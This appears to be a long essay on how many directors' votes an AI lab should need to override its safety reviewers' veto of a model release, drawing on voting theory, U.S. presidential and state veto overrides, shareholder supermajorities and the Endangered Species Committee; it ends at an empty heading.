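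The lab should require the smallest number of votes whose ratio is at least the harm of a wrong override divided by the harm of wrongly keeping the block. That number is six if the two errors are equally harmful, seven if a wrong override is 50 times as harmful, and eight if it is 500 times as harmful. Li and Hai (2026) prove in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that the best threshold never falls as a wrong acceptance becomes more harmful.

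The answer is six votes rather than five, even though the two errors are equally harmful, because the lab's directors lean towards approval and the extra vote corrects for that. If they were right 75 per cent of the time in both cases, five votes would be enough. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2016), in *Is Diversity in Capabilities Desirable When Adding Decision Makers?*, found that uneven accuracy also makes new members less useful when a group decides by simple majority and both answers are equally likely. Two new members whose accuracy is the same in both cases improve such a group's decisions more than two with the same average accuracy but an uneven record.

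Sometimes no number of votes is enough to justify an override. Nitzan and Paroush show that a decision maker should ignore the advisers when even a unanimous panel couldn't outweigh the prior odds and the relative harm of each kind of mistake. At the example lab, this happens when a wrong override would do more than about 6,800 times as much harm as a wrongly kept block. The lab would then do better with an absolute veto, most plausibly for a permanent step such as publishing a model's weights.

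These figures assume equal prior odds that a model is safe or dangerous, which leaves out the review board's objection. If the reviewers are any good, most of the models they block will be dangerous. Suppose four out of five are. The lab should then multiply its cost ratio by four before looking up the number of votes required. With equal costs, the requirement stays at six votes. If a wrong override costs 50 times as much, the ratio becomes 200 and the requirement rises from seven votes to eight.

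The calculation relies on costs that can only be estimated. If a wrong override led to $200 billion in damage, which OpenAI would class as severe, and a needless delay cost the lab $1 billion, the ratio would be 200 and the directors would need eight votes. But if a dangerous model led to an attack only one time in a hundred, the expected damage would be $2 billion, the ratio would be two and six votes would be enough. Two honest directors could disagree about that probability by a factor of a hundred. The calculation can rule out a careless choice, such as requiring only five votes to override a veto of a model that might help someone make a weapon, but it can't determine whether to require seven or eight.

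The threshold should also be higher when directors are less accurate. If they supported wrong overrides 40 per cent of the time and right ones 70 per cent of the time, an override would need all nine votes at a cost ratio of 50, and even a unanimous vote wouldn't be enough at 500. A board that knows little about biology shouldn't have a lower threshold because its members are distinguished in other fields.

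The size of the group matters too. For equally accurate voters, Nitzan and Paroush give the best share of votes as a formula:

Share needed = ½ [1 + ln *R* / (*n* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)))]

Here *p* is each voter's accuracy, *n* is the number of voters, and *R* is the cost ratio multiplied by the prior odds. If *p* is 75 per cent and *R* is 50, a board of nine needs seven votes, or 78 per cent. An assembly of 101 equally accurate and independent voters would need only 53, or 52 per cent. In this model the strength of the evidence depends on the margin between yes and no votes, and a given margin is a smaller share of a larger group. A fraction that suits a parliament may therefore be too low for a small board. However, the model assumes that voters decide independently, which neither members of parliament nor directors do.

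### When directors vote together

Suppose the chief executive, a co-founder and two investors' representatives sit on the lab's board and always vote the same way. They support a wrong override 30 per cent of the time, like any single director. When they do, at least two of the other five directors must join them, which happens 47 per cent of the time. When they don't, the other five can't reach six votes. Wrong overrides therefore pass under the six-vote rule 14 per cent of the time, up from 2.5 per cent when all nine directors vote independently. Right overrides pass less often, 79 per cent of the time instead of 91.

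Without the bloc, a vote of six to three was good evidence for the release. If the bloc is among the six, the board has really produced three opinions in favour and three against. Because these directors lean towards approval, that split is more than twice as likely when the override is wrong as when it is right. The lab would be releasing the model even though the vote is evidence for the reviewers' position.

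It could respond by raising the requirement to seven votes, or by keeping it at six and requiring at least three of the five directors outside the bloc to agree. The table compares the two remedies. In each cell, the first percentage is the share of wrong overrides that pass, and the second is the share of right overrides that pass.

| Rule | All nine vote independently | Four vote as a bloc |
|---|---|---|
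| 6 of 9 | 2.5% / 91.4% | 14.2% / 79.5% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.4% / 73.8% | 4.9% / 75.4% |
| 6 of 9, including 3 of the 5 outside the bloc | 2.3% / 89.3% | 4.9% / 75.4% |

If the four directors vote as a bloc, the separate majority and the seven-vote rule work equally well. If they vote independently, the seven-vote rule blocks about a sixth of the correct overrides, while the separate majority blocks almost none. The lab usually won't know in advance how closely its directors will vote together, so the separate majority is the better choice.

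The advantage of requiring a separate majority grows with the size of the chief executive's bloc. Suppose six directors owe their seats to him and support every release he wants. Under a six-vote rule, their votes are enough to pass any override he seeks. A seven-vote rule also requires the agreement of one of the other three directors, and 66 per cent of wrong overrides would still pass. Requiring a separate majority of those three means two must agree, which lowers the share to 22 per cent. An eight-vote rule would have the same effect, but the lab would have to guess the size of the bloc to know that it needed eight votes.

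Because an override needs a separate majority of the five outside directors, three of them could block one that the other six directors supported. That is tolerable if those three have examined the evidence, but much less so if they object to the company's whole business. A sensible lab would consider this risk when choosing outside directors, and would define independence by their ties to management as well as by the shares they own.

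Five directors with no financial stake in the company can still make the same error, because they may all read the same management summary and miss the same flaw in the test. Li and Hai model this by splitting each voter's judgement into a part shared with the other voters and a private part. Adding voters averages out the private errors but not the shared one. In their model, if each voter is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the correlation between the underlying judgements is 0.5, even an infinitely large group deciding by majority would be wrong about 12 per cent of the time. If the voters' errors were independent, the group's error rate would shrink towards zero as voters were added.

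Li and Hai also measured shared errors by collecting 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which judged factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. When one model answered the same question several times, its errors were almost perfectly correlated. Errors by open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Compared with simple majority voting, setting the threshold according to how harmful each type of error is reduced the panels' average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on Li and Hai's scale. Also accounting for the correlations reduced it only slightly further, to 50.77. The panels loosely resemble a board of directors at best, since the models didn't talk to one another and had no jobs at risk. But the result is directly relevant to a lab that asks several AI models to check a safety case, or whose directors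 all rely on the same model to summarise one.

Shared errors can also make a unanimous vote less convincing than a divided one. Suppose a flawed test makes a dangerous model look harmless to everyone, while a safe model usually leaves one or two directors with doubts. A vote of nine to nothing may then mean the test misled the whole board. Li and Hai show that this can happen when errors are more correlated in bad cases than in good ones. *When Consensus Acquits* reaches a similar conclusion about judges who may have been captured, and cites the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court whose rule treated unanimous convictions with suspicion. The lab shouldn't copy that rule, because a chief executive could satisfy it by asking one loyal director to vote no. It could instead have outside experts repeat the weapons test whenever all nine directors vote to override.

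### Why unanimity can backfire

A lab that fears a wrong override most might require all nine votes. If directors vote on their own reading of the evidence, only about one wrong override in 50,000 would pass. In a 1998 study of juries, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed why people may not vote that way. As *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* explains, people who think it worse to convict an innocent defendant than to acquit a guilty one will naturally want to require more votes to convict. But doing so can make wrongful convictions more likely. Under unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent person never falls to zero, however large the jury.

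Under a unanimity rule, a director who doubts that the model is safe can change the outcome only if the other eight have all voted to override. If those eight voted on their own readings of the evidence, their votes outweigh her doubt by about 731 to one. She should then vote to override too, unless she thinks a wrong override is more than 731 times as bad as wrongly keeping the block. But the other eight can reason the same way, and if they do, the board can no longer tell from their votes what they think of the evidence.

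In equilibrium, a doubtful director is indifferent between voting yes and voting no. At the example lab, if the two kinds of error are equally harmful and the prior odds are equal, each doubtful director would vote yes about 73 per cent of the time. The unanimity rule would then pass 14.7 per cent of wrong overrides and 60.2 per cent of right ones. A bare-majority rule requiring five yes votes would do better on both counts if directors voted honestly, passing 9.9 per cent of wrong overrides and 98 per cent of right ones.

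This result depends on how the directors weigh the two errors, so it is less alarming for a safety veto than it looks. If they consider a wrong override 50 times as bad as a wrongly upheld veto, a doubtful director votes yes only about 20 per cent of the time, and wrong overrides pass 0.06 per cent of the time. Correct overrides pass only 21 per cent of the time, so unanimity is still a poor rule, but the problem is now that it blocks too many of them.

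People do vote strategically to some extent. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) had groups of three or six people make jury-like decisions, some by majority and some by unanimity. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. Group decisions matched the theory less well than individual votes did. The participants also had far less at stake than a director who may have to defend a vote in court.

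Directors can also talk before they vote, so a doubtful director could tell the others what worries her. Some people defend unanimity because it forces a group to hear out its last dissenter. But Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than people had thought. A lone dissenter on a company's board may also face more pressure than a juror, because she has to keep working with the other eight directors.

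*Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) shows that, for thresholds below unanimity, members who share the same goals have good reason to vote honestly only if the threshold is the best one for those goals. Suppose the rule requires seven votes, but the directors think wrongly overriding a veto is as bad as wrongly upholding one. A doubtful director's vote matters only when six others have voted yes. Counting her own doubt, opinion is then six to three, which favours the release by 8.4 to one, so she should set her doubt aside and vote yes. If the directors think a wrong override is 50 times as bad, she would need odds of 50 to one, so she should vote no. A founder who wants a strict threshold should therefore also give the directors a duty to weigh safety heavily, as OpenAI's charter does when it tells directors to consider only the mission in safety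 decisions. Otherwise the directors may vote yes despite their doubts, which would undo part of the strictness.

### Matching the reviewers' majority

The lab could tie the majority needed for an override to the review board's own vote instead of fixing it in advance. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a contract with an outside ethics board could let the directors override a decision if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board. They offer this as an example in a single sentence and don't defend it in detail. The idea deserves a closer look because it avoids an arbitrary number and treats the two bodies as equals.

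The phrase "same voting majority" has two possible meanings. It could refer to the rule the ethics board votes under. The example lab's review board blocks a release with four votes out of seven, a simple majority, so the directors could override it with five votes out of nine. This is a weak check, because the veto would hold only when fewer than five directors wanted the release, and a chief executive who proposes a release can usually count on enough votes to override the veto.

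The phrase could also mean the share of reviewers who actually voted to block. If four of seven did, or 57 per cent, an override would need six of nine directors. If the reviewers were unanimous, the directors would have to be unanimous too. This version is appealing because a narrow vote to block is weaker evidence of danger than a unanimous one, so directors should need fewer votes to override it.

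We can test this logic with the error model. Suppose each reviewer votes to block a dangerous model with probability 0.8 and a safe one with probability 0.3, and half of the models they review are dangerous. After a four-to-three vote to block, the model is 1.2 times as likely to be dangerous as safe, which is close to the even odds before the vote. The ratio is 11 after a vote of five to two, 103 after six to one and 959 after seven to nothing. The lab can multiply each ratio by the cost ratio and look up how many directors' votes should outweigh the result.

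| Reviewers' vote to block | Directors needed to match the share | Best number if errors cost the same | Best number if a wrong override costs 50 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 5–2 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 6–1 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 7–0 | 9 | 9 | No override |

When the errors are equally harmful, matching the reviewers' share gives the best number of votes in every row. This is partly luck, because other assumptions about accuracy would change some of the numbers, but it shows that the idea is roughly sound. Its flaw is that it ignores how much harm a mistake would do. For a weapons risk, the lab would need about one more vote than the reviewers' share implies, and it could not override a unanimous veto.

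The rule for overriding a unanimous veto also avoids much of the problem with unanimity. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a doubtful director whose eight colleagues have all voted yes still has to weigh the votes of the seven reviewers who voted no. The reviewers' votes count 959 to one against the release and the directors' votes count 731 to one in favour, so she has good reason to vote on her doubt. That holds only if she treats the reviewers' votes as evidence. A director who sees the review board as an obstacle will set her doubt aside, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors do.

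All of this assumes that the directors know something the reviewers don't. If both groups read the same test report, nine directors who vote to override may have no new evidence, only a different tolerance for risk. Even a unanimous vote can't replace the longer tests that the lab's testers wanted.

Tying the number to the reviewers' vote would also change how reviewers behave. Under the ordinary rule, a fifth vote to block makes no difference once four reviewers have agreed. Under a matching rule, it raises the number of directors needed from six to seven, so a reviewer with mild doubts may join the majority to make the veto harder to override. A chief executive has the opposite incentive, and by placing one loyal member on the review board, he can make sure that no veto is ever unanimous and that eight directors will always be enough. The lab could limit this by having somebody else appoint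 reviewers. It should also write the number of directors required for each split into the rule, to prevent arguments about what "the same majority" means after a model has been blocked.

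## Supermajority thresholds in legislatures and shareholder votes

American legislatures have voted on veto overrides since the 1790s, so they have a record that AI companies lack. To override a president's veto, two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber of Congress must pass the bill again. By early November 2026, Congress had overridden 112 of 2,599 vetoes, or about one in 23, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says he will be 'Mr Veto'*. The official tally in the U.S. Senate's *Vetoes by President Donald J. Trump* was 2,597 before Trump vetoed two more bills in December 2025.

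### Presidents and Congress

The one-in-23 figure includes pocket vetoes, which Congress had no chance to override. With a regular veto, the president returns the bill with his objections, and Congress can vote to override him. But if Congress adjourns within ten days of sending him a bill, not counting Sundays, he can kill it by leaving it unsigned. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Presidential Vetoes* classes this pocket veto as absolute. Congress can only pass a new bill.

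The Congressional Research Service (2019), Congress's research agency, counted 1,510 regular vetoes and 1,066 pocket vetoes up to July 2019. Presidents have issued 23 vetoes since then. Congress has overridden 7.3 to 7.4 per cent of regular vetoes, the only kind it can vote to override, depending on how many of those 23 were regular.

Congressional leaders often skip the override vote on a regular veto when they expect to lose. George W. Bush and Barack Obama vetoed 24 bills between them. Congress tried to override 12 of those vetoes and succeeded with five, which is 21 per cent of the vetoes and 42 per cent of the attempts.

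The rate also varies widely from one president to another, as Hindustan Times' figures show.

| President | Vetoes | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Johnson (1865–1869) | 29 | 15 |
| Franklin D. Roosevelt (1933–1945) | 635 | 9 |
| George W. Bush (2001–2009) | 12 | 4 |
| Barack Obama (2009–2017) | 12 | 1 |
| Joe Biden (2021–2025) | 13 | 0 |
| Donald Trump (both terms, to November 2026) | 12 | 1 |

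All six presidents faced the same two-thirds rule. Roosevelt's party controlled Congress throughout his presidency, while Johnson's opponents dominated it. Bush vetoed one bill in his first six years. After the Democrats won both chambers, he vetoed 11 in two years, and Congress overrode four of the 11. A president's veto record therefore depends heavily on how many allies he has in Congress.

An override vote can depend more on the vetoer's allies than on the merits of the bill. In December 2025 Trump vetoed bills for a water pipeline in Colorado and a flood control project on tribal land in Florida. Both had passed Congress unanimously, according to Reuters' *Republican-led House fails to override Trump vetoes*. In January the House failed to override either veto. The Colorado bill got 248 of the 285 votes it needed, according to *House Fails to Override Trump Vetoes of Colo., Fla. Projects*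 (Barron, 2026). The Florida bill got 236 of the 424 votes cast, 47 short of two-thirds.

Neither bill had changed since the unanimous votes. AP's *House refuses to override Trump veto of clean water project in Colorado* explained that Republicans chose to avoid a fight with the president in an election year over bills of little national importance. Party leaders did not tell members how to vote. Similarly, a director at the example lab who would have approved the model if nobody had objected may still be unwilling to overrule the review board, so counting the directors who like the release would overstate the votes for an override.

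### The veto pivot

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel's theory of the veto pivot identifies which lawmaker decides whether a veto stands. It arranges lawmakers along a line by what they want, for example from the lowest spending to the highest. The veto pivot is the member whose vote completes the majority needed for an override. *Veto Override Requirements and Executive Success* (McGrath, Rogowski and Ryan, 2018) applies the theory to American states.

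Suppose a legislature of nine is setting the budget for a water project. Four members belong to the governor's party and want to spend $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $4 million. The five members of the majority party want $7 million, $8 million, $9 million, $10 million and $11 million. The governor wants $1 million. If no bill becomes law, last year's budget of $2 million continues.

If five votes are enough to override, the governor's opinion makes no difference. The median member wants $7 million, and the majority party can pass that budget by itself. If an override needs two-thirds, the majority party needs a sixth vote. The member who wants $4 million is the easiest to win over, so she is the veto pivot. She would rather keep last year's $2 million than spend $7 million, because $2 million is closer to what she wants. But she prefers anything between $2 million and $6 million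 to last year's budget, so the legislature can pass a budget of just under $6 million. If an override needs seven votes, the pivot is the member who wants $3 million, and the budget has to stay under $4 million.

A change in one seat can make the veto ineffective. If the pivot loses her seat to someone who wants to spend $7 million, the majority party has six votes and can spend that much whatever the governor does. Real margins can be almost this thin. In 1866, the Senate overrode Johnson's veto of the Civil Rights Act by 33 to 15, one vote more than the 32 it needed.

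The threshold matters only if the governor's views are far enough from the legislature's. A governor who wanted $5 million would sign the $7 million budget because he too would prefer it to $2 million. For the same reason, a high threshold gives safety reviewers little extra influence if they mostly agree with the directors, but much more if they are considerably more cautious.

### Bargaining before the vote

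In the two-thirds example, the veto cuts the budget by more than $1 million without the governor having to use it. Alexander Hamilton similarly predicted that the president's veto would often have a "silent and unperceived though forcible" effect.

Charles Cameron, another political scientist, took this reasoning further. McGrath and colleagues cite his result that if each side knew exactly what the other wanted, no veto would ever stand. Lawmakers would not bother with a bill they knew would fail, and would instead pass the best one they could get. Vetoes that stand therefore suggest that one side misjudged the other or wanted the fight. Roosevelt sometimes asked his aides for "something I can veto" to remind Congress that it had to deal with him.

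In Cameron's account, presidents also use vetoes to build a reputation. A president who finds a compromise acceptable may veto it anyway so that Congress thinks he is hard to satisfy and offers him more next time. Trump described a similar plan in an interview published before the polls closed in the November 2026 midterm elections. Outlook India's *Trump's 'Mr Veto' Strategy* reported that he expected repeated vetoes to push the Democrats towards negotiation if they took control of either chamber. Reuters reported that he thought this would take "a month or two".

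The two vetoes of December 2025 fit the other half of the theory. The White House had not threatened to veto either bill, so the sponsors had no reason to offer changes.

Presidents usually warn Congress before vetoing a bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* examined the 963 formal statements that the two White Houses sent to Congress about non-spending bills. Of these, 347 threatened a veto. In 294 of those cases (85 per cent), the bill never reached the president. The presidents signed the bill in 38 cases and vetoed it in 15. An override rate covers at most those 15 cases, so it does not show what happened to the bills in the other 332.

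Most bills fail whether or not a president objects to them, so the 85 per cent figure doesn't measure how well threats work either. The Congressional Research Service warned that its method could not isolate the effect of a threat. The service did not check whether lawmakers had moved the contents of a failed bill into another one, and it counted a bill twice if the White House had threatened it twice.

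The wording of a veto threat was a good guide to whether the president would carry it out. When Congress passed a bill despite a threat that the president himself intended to veto it, he did so in 12 of 17 cases, compared with three of 36 when the threat was only that his advisers would recommend a veto. The milder wording leaves room for a deal. In 2009, for example, the Obama administration supported a defence bill in the House but warned that advisers would recommend a veto if one provision stayed in the final version.

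Safety reviewers can bargain in the same way. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally requested two delays and, by Zico Kolter's account, caused many others by asking for more data. A count of formal requests would miss those other delays. At the example lab, a year without an override might mean that the directors respect the reviewers' judgement, or that the reviewers never block a model the directors want.

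### How much the threshold matters in American states

McCarty and Poole recount that some framers of the American constitution wanted an absolute veto, while others wanted an easier override or a veto that also required the consent of a panel of judges. The framers did not derive the two-thirds override threshold from a theory. Overriding a president's veto also takes a two-thirds vote in Argentina, Chile and Mexico, but three-fifths in Uruguay and a simple majority in Brazil and Peru. These countries differ in so many other ways that comparing them reveals little about the threshold itself.

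American states set different thresholds for overriding a governor's veto. Six require a simple majority, seven require three-fifths and 37 require two-thirds. McGrath and colleagues used these differences to test whether a higher threshold gets governors more of what they want. Each year a governor proposes a budget and the legislature passes its own version, so the researchers measured the governor's success by the gap between the two. They used budgets for fiscal years 1987 to 2011, in inflation-adjusted dollars per person.

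They then compared states that required a supermajority with states that required only a majority. They controlled for the previous year's gap, the state's economy, the governor's support in the legislature and whether the governor could veto individual spending items. Enacted budgets were between $20 and $33 per person closer to the governor's request in the supermajority states. For Alabama, a majority state with 4.8 million people, that would be between $96 million and $158 million a year.

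The effect is modest beside state budgets that averaged well over $1,000 per person, and the estimate is imprecise. The simplest model puts it at about $24 per person, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly $2 to $45. Even that interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats each governor as a separate group, although the threshold is set at the state level and only six states have a simple majority rule.

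The evidence on the exact fraction is weaker still. Governors in two-thirds states did better than those in majority states in every version of the analysis, but the difference between three-fifths and majority states was not statistically significant. McGrath and colleagues point out that few states use three-fifths, and that several of those also need a supermajority to pass a budget, which makes the effect of the override rule hard to separate. The study therefore gives reasonable support for the idea that a supermajority strengthens a veto, but it doesn't show how much stronger the veto becomes when the threshold rises from 60 to 67 per cent.

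The states did not adopt their rules at random, so if those with weak override rules also have a tradition of weak governors, that tradition could explain part of the result. McGrath and colleagues reply that states set their override rules in their constitutions and do not regularly change them, and that the majority states are about average in population and in how professional their legislatures are. They concede they could not fully rule out differences in political culture.

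They also found that the threshold helped most when the governor's views were extreme relative to the legislature's, as Krehbiel's theory predicts. This finding matters most for a safety veto because a high threshold gives the most power to the reviewers who disagree most with the directors, whether they have understood a danger the directors missed or would object to almost any model.

### Shareholder votes

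Companies use supermajorities too. A company's charter, its founding document, may require the holders of two-thirds or even 80 per cent of all outstanding shares to approve a merger or a change to the charter. Many small investors never vote, which under such a rule has the same effect as voting against the proposal.

Suppose a company's directors ask shareholders to abolish an 80 per cent rule, and doing so requires the support of 80 per cent of all shares. Investors with 75 per cent of the shares vote, and 99 per cent of those votes are in favour. The proposal fails because its supporters hold only 74.25 per cent of all shares, and at that turnout it would have failed even if the vote had been unanimous. Under a two-thirds rule, it could have passed with the same turnout, but only if at least 89 per cent of the votes cast were in favour.

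When an override fails in Congress, it is usually because enough members voted against it, but a shareholder proposal can fail even when almost no one votes against it. Under an 80 per cent rule, a founder who holds just over 20 per cent of the shares can block any change on her own.

Critics say these rules entrench managers by protecting them from investors who might replace them or sell the company. The best-known evidence comes from *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (2009), by Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell. They counted how many of six protective provisions each company had. Two of the six were supermajority requirements, one for mergers and one for charter amendments. Companies with more of these provisions tended to have lower market values relative to their assets.

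It is harder to show that the provisions lowered the values. Managers of a company whose value is already low have more reason to fear a takeover, so they may adopt the provisions as protection. A third cause, such as a declining industry, could also lead to both the low value and the provisions. An index that adds six provisions together doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the supermajority rules.

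Even if the provisions did cause the lower values, that would not settle whether an AI company should make its safety veto hard to override. Investors may put a lower value on a company because its reviewers can block profitable releases, which is what the veto is for. Entrenchment is also a concern for AI companies, because a supermajority rule protects whoever benefits from leaving things as they are. A high threshold for overrides protects the reviewers, but a high threshold for changing the charter could protect a chief executive who already controls who the reviewers are.

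### From 435 members to nine

The low override rate in Congress is a poor guide to how often a company would override its safety reviewers. In January 2026, party loyalty helped the president who had cast the vetoes. On a company's board, loyalty is more likely to help the chief executive, who is asking for the override. Reviewers have no allies among the directors unless someone deliberately provides them, for instance by letting a mission guardian appoint several seats. Without such allies, reviewers would be closer to the position of Johnson, whose vetoes were often overridden, than to that of Roosevelt, whose vetoes rarely were.

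A vetoed bill needs a two-thirds vote in each of two separately elected chambers to become law. The example lab has only one board, so a two-thirds threshold is easier to meet there.

Legislators vote in public, and voters can punish them for how they vote. This gives them a reason to take a dangerous decision seriously, but also to posture. Directors normally vote in private, so they can change their minds without embarrassment, but they can also give in to the chief executive without outsiders finding out.

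An override campaign works differently when few people vote. Supporters of the Colorado pipeline needed 37 more votes, too many to win with private favours. A chief executive who is one vote short on a board of nine can focus on a single director. The pivot in Krehbiel's theory is a position on a line, but on a small board it is a particular person whose reappointment or business interests someone can threaten. A small board also removes some of the choices between thresholds that legislatures argue over. With nine seats, three-fifths and two-thirds both require six votes.

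Bargaining over vetoes carries over to AI companies better than the vote counts do. It doesn't depend on party divisions. According to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*, Colorado and California had the highest state veto rates in the 2025–2026 sessions, and in both the governor's own party controlled the legislature. Reviewers and developers meet again over each new model, so a reviewer's reputation for firmness can affect what developers propose next. Many releases can also be adjusted much as a budget can, though publishing the weights leaves less to bargain over. The lab could offer its model to a hundred vetted customers, add a filter for questions about biology or wait for a longer test.

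The state study also suggests a better way to measure a safety veto's effect than counting overrides. McGrath and colleagues compared what governors requested with what legislatures enacted. An AI company could compare the release plan its developers first submitted with the one it carried out, and record which changes the reviewers had asked for. This comparison would capture delays and added safeguards that never come to a vote, but it would still miss some of the reviewers' influence, because developers who expect objections would already have made their first plan more cautious.

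## The conditions for an override

Under a two-thirds threshold alone, six of the example lab's nine directors could override the review board without reading the test report. To prevent this, the lab can attach conditions to the vote. It can allow overrides only on certain grounds, require the directors to make specific findings, guarantee the reviewers a hearing and keep people with a conflict of interest out of the decision. It can also set deadlines, require safeguards and make every override expire.

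American wildlife law sets unusually elaborate conditions for an override. The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to carry out, fund or permit projects likely to threaten a protected species' survival or ruin its critical habitat. The Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the God Squad, can exempt a project if five of its seven members agree. Six members are senior federal officials, and the president appoints the seventh from the affected state.

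### What the Committee must find

Congress created the Committee in 1978, after the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam at Tellico, Tennessee, to protect a small fish called the snail darter. The Act allowed almost no exceptions at the time, so its protection worked like an absolute veto.

Federal biologists assess a project before anyone can apply for an exemption. If they conclude that it would jeopardise a species, they suggest an alternative that would avoid the harm, if there is one. Agencies usually accept the alternative. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)*, only six projects had led to an application by 2017, and three of those applications ended before the Committee decided.

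The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation* reproduces the law. At least five members, voting in person, must find that:

- the project has no reasonable and prudent alternative;
- its benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses of action that would conserve the species, and it is in the public interest;
- it matters to a whole region or the nation;
- neither the agency nor the applicant made an irreversible commitment of resources that ruled out alternatives after the biologists' review began.

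The second finding compares the project with its alternatives, a harder test than comparing it with doing nothing. At the example lab, the directors would have to decide whether a full release was clearly better than offering the model to a hundred vetted customers. The last finding stops applicants from spending so much that a refusal looks wasteful. A lab could similarly refuse to consider an override if the product team had signed up customers or announced a launch date before the reviewers voted.

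The Committee must base its findings on a record. The secretary of the interior (or of commerce, for most marine species) has 20 days to check that the applicant seriously considered alternatives. An independent administrative law judge then holds a formal hearing with witnesses. The secretary has 140 days to report to the Committee, which has another 30 to decide, so the process can take 190 days from the application. The biologists who reviewed the project may testify at the hearing but not act as advisers there. The Committee's meetings and records are open to the public.

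When the Committee grants an exemption, it must also order measures to limit the damage, such as breeding the animals, moving them or buying habitat. The applicant pays for these measures at the same time as the rest of the project and reports on them every year until they are complete. The Committee may not consider an exemption at all if the secretary of state certifies that the exemption would break a treaty.

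The rules on conflicts of interest are much weaker. The interior secretary chairs the Committee and votes even when an Interior Department agency wants the exemption, as happened in 1992 and 2026.

### The decisions of 1979 and 1992

The Committee considered two dams in January 1979. It refused to exempt Tellico because, even with the dam almost complete, the members did not think its benefits clearly outweighed those of the alternatives. It exempted Grayrocks in Wyoming, which threatened the whooping crane's habitat on the Platte River, on conditions meant to protect that habitat. The required findings mattered, since a project with powerful supporters failed to meet them. Later that year, Congress passed a law ordering the completion of Tellico anyway.

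In 1992 the Bureau of Land Management, part of the Interior Department, asked the Endangered Species Committee to let it go ahead with 44 timber sales in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lived. The Committee exempted 13 of them. LexPlug's *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee Case Brief* gives the vote as five to two, the narrowest margin possible for an exemption.

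Shortly before the vote, two news agencies reported that the White House had summoned at least three members and pressed them to support the exemption. A lawyer for the environmental groups challenging the decision said his sources believed the pressure might have changed at least one vote. If the vote was five to two, one changed vote would have decided the outcome.

In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that such private contacts would be illegal, even if they came from the president. The Committee had to decide specific disputes on a public record after a hearing, much as a court does, and the other side could not answer arguments that members heard in private. The Committee neither admitted nor denied the contacts, and the judges sent the matter back for an administrative law judge to investigate. The order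 in *Portland Audubon Soc. v. Oregon Lands Coalition* specified a judge from another, neutral agency. The Bureau of Land Management later withdrew its application.

While an override was pending, the example lab could require that any argument to the directors about the blocked model be made in writing, with a copy to the reviewers and time for them to reply. It couldn't forbid all contact between the chief executive and the directors, because a chief executive has to talk privately with directors to run the company. A director who had already promised the chief executive their vote would have to stay out of the decision.

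### An exemption without findings

The Act also contains a much shorter route to an exemption. If the secretary of defence finds that national security requires one, the Committee "shall grant" it. The law doesn't define national security or specify what the finding must contain, as the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) points out.

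Nobody had used this route before 13 March 2026, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth requested an exemption for all federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. The Committee met 18 days later and approved it unanimously. According to E&E News' *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections*, all six members who voted said the law left them no discretion. Because none of them needed to be persuaded, the five-vote requirement gave no protection.

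The Committee would have struggled to make the ordinary findings. In 2025 federal biologists concluded that ships serving the oil and gas industry were likely to jeopardise Rice's whale, whose population was estimated at 51 in an earlier survey. But they also described an alternative that would avoid the danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) reports that companies had been following that alternative, so the Committee could hardly have found that no reasonable alternative existed.

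The government had denied no permits, so there was not even a block to override, according to Earthjustice's *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections*. Hegseth worried that lawsuits might lead a court to strike down the biologists' opinion and disrupt production. He wrote that litigation was already "beginning to chill" development, according to E&E News' *Trump officials focus on litigation in endangered species exemption*. His fear had some basis, because a court had struck down the previous opinion in 2024. But the court postponed the effect of its ruling, and the biologists replaced the opinion without a gap.

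The Endangered Species Committee (2026) concluded in its order that the usual application, findings and mitigation duty did not apply to this route. In 2017, the Congressional Research Service had thought that the Committee would still need to receive the secretary's report before voting, even though the result of the vote was already fixed. The Committee kept the protective measures already in the Gulf programme and argued that these would satisfy the mitigation duty if it did apply. The exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through about 2029. It could last for decades, since biologists assessed each lease over a projected life of 40 years.

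Challengers have had little success in court. In June a federal judge in Maryland dismissed a lawsuit over the biologists' opinion because the exemption had made it moot, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision*. A court in Washington later dismissed three challenges to the exemption itself, ruling that only appeals courts could hear them. Environmental groups had dropped their petitions in the appeals court by December, according to Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026). Oil and gas interests brought the remaining case, which the court will hear in January 2027, over whether the Committee can require mitigation at all. None of these rulings decides whether Hegseth's finding was adequate.

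A lab could make the same mistake by writing careful conditions and then letting the chief executive suspend them by declaring a "competitive emergency". In a real emergency, such as criminals exploiting a flaw in hospital software that the blocked model could find a way to repair, waiting six months would be absurd. The lab could instead let the directors approve that one use for a few days, with the reviewers present, and still hold the full hearing before any wider release.

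### A one-way rule, a single ground and an expiry date

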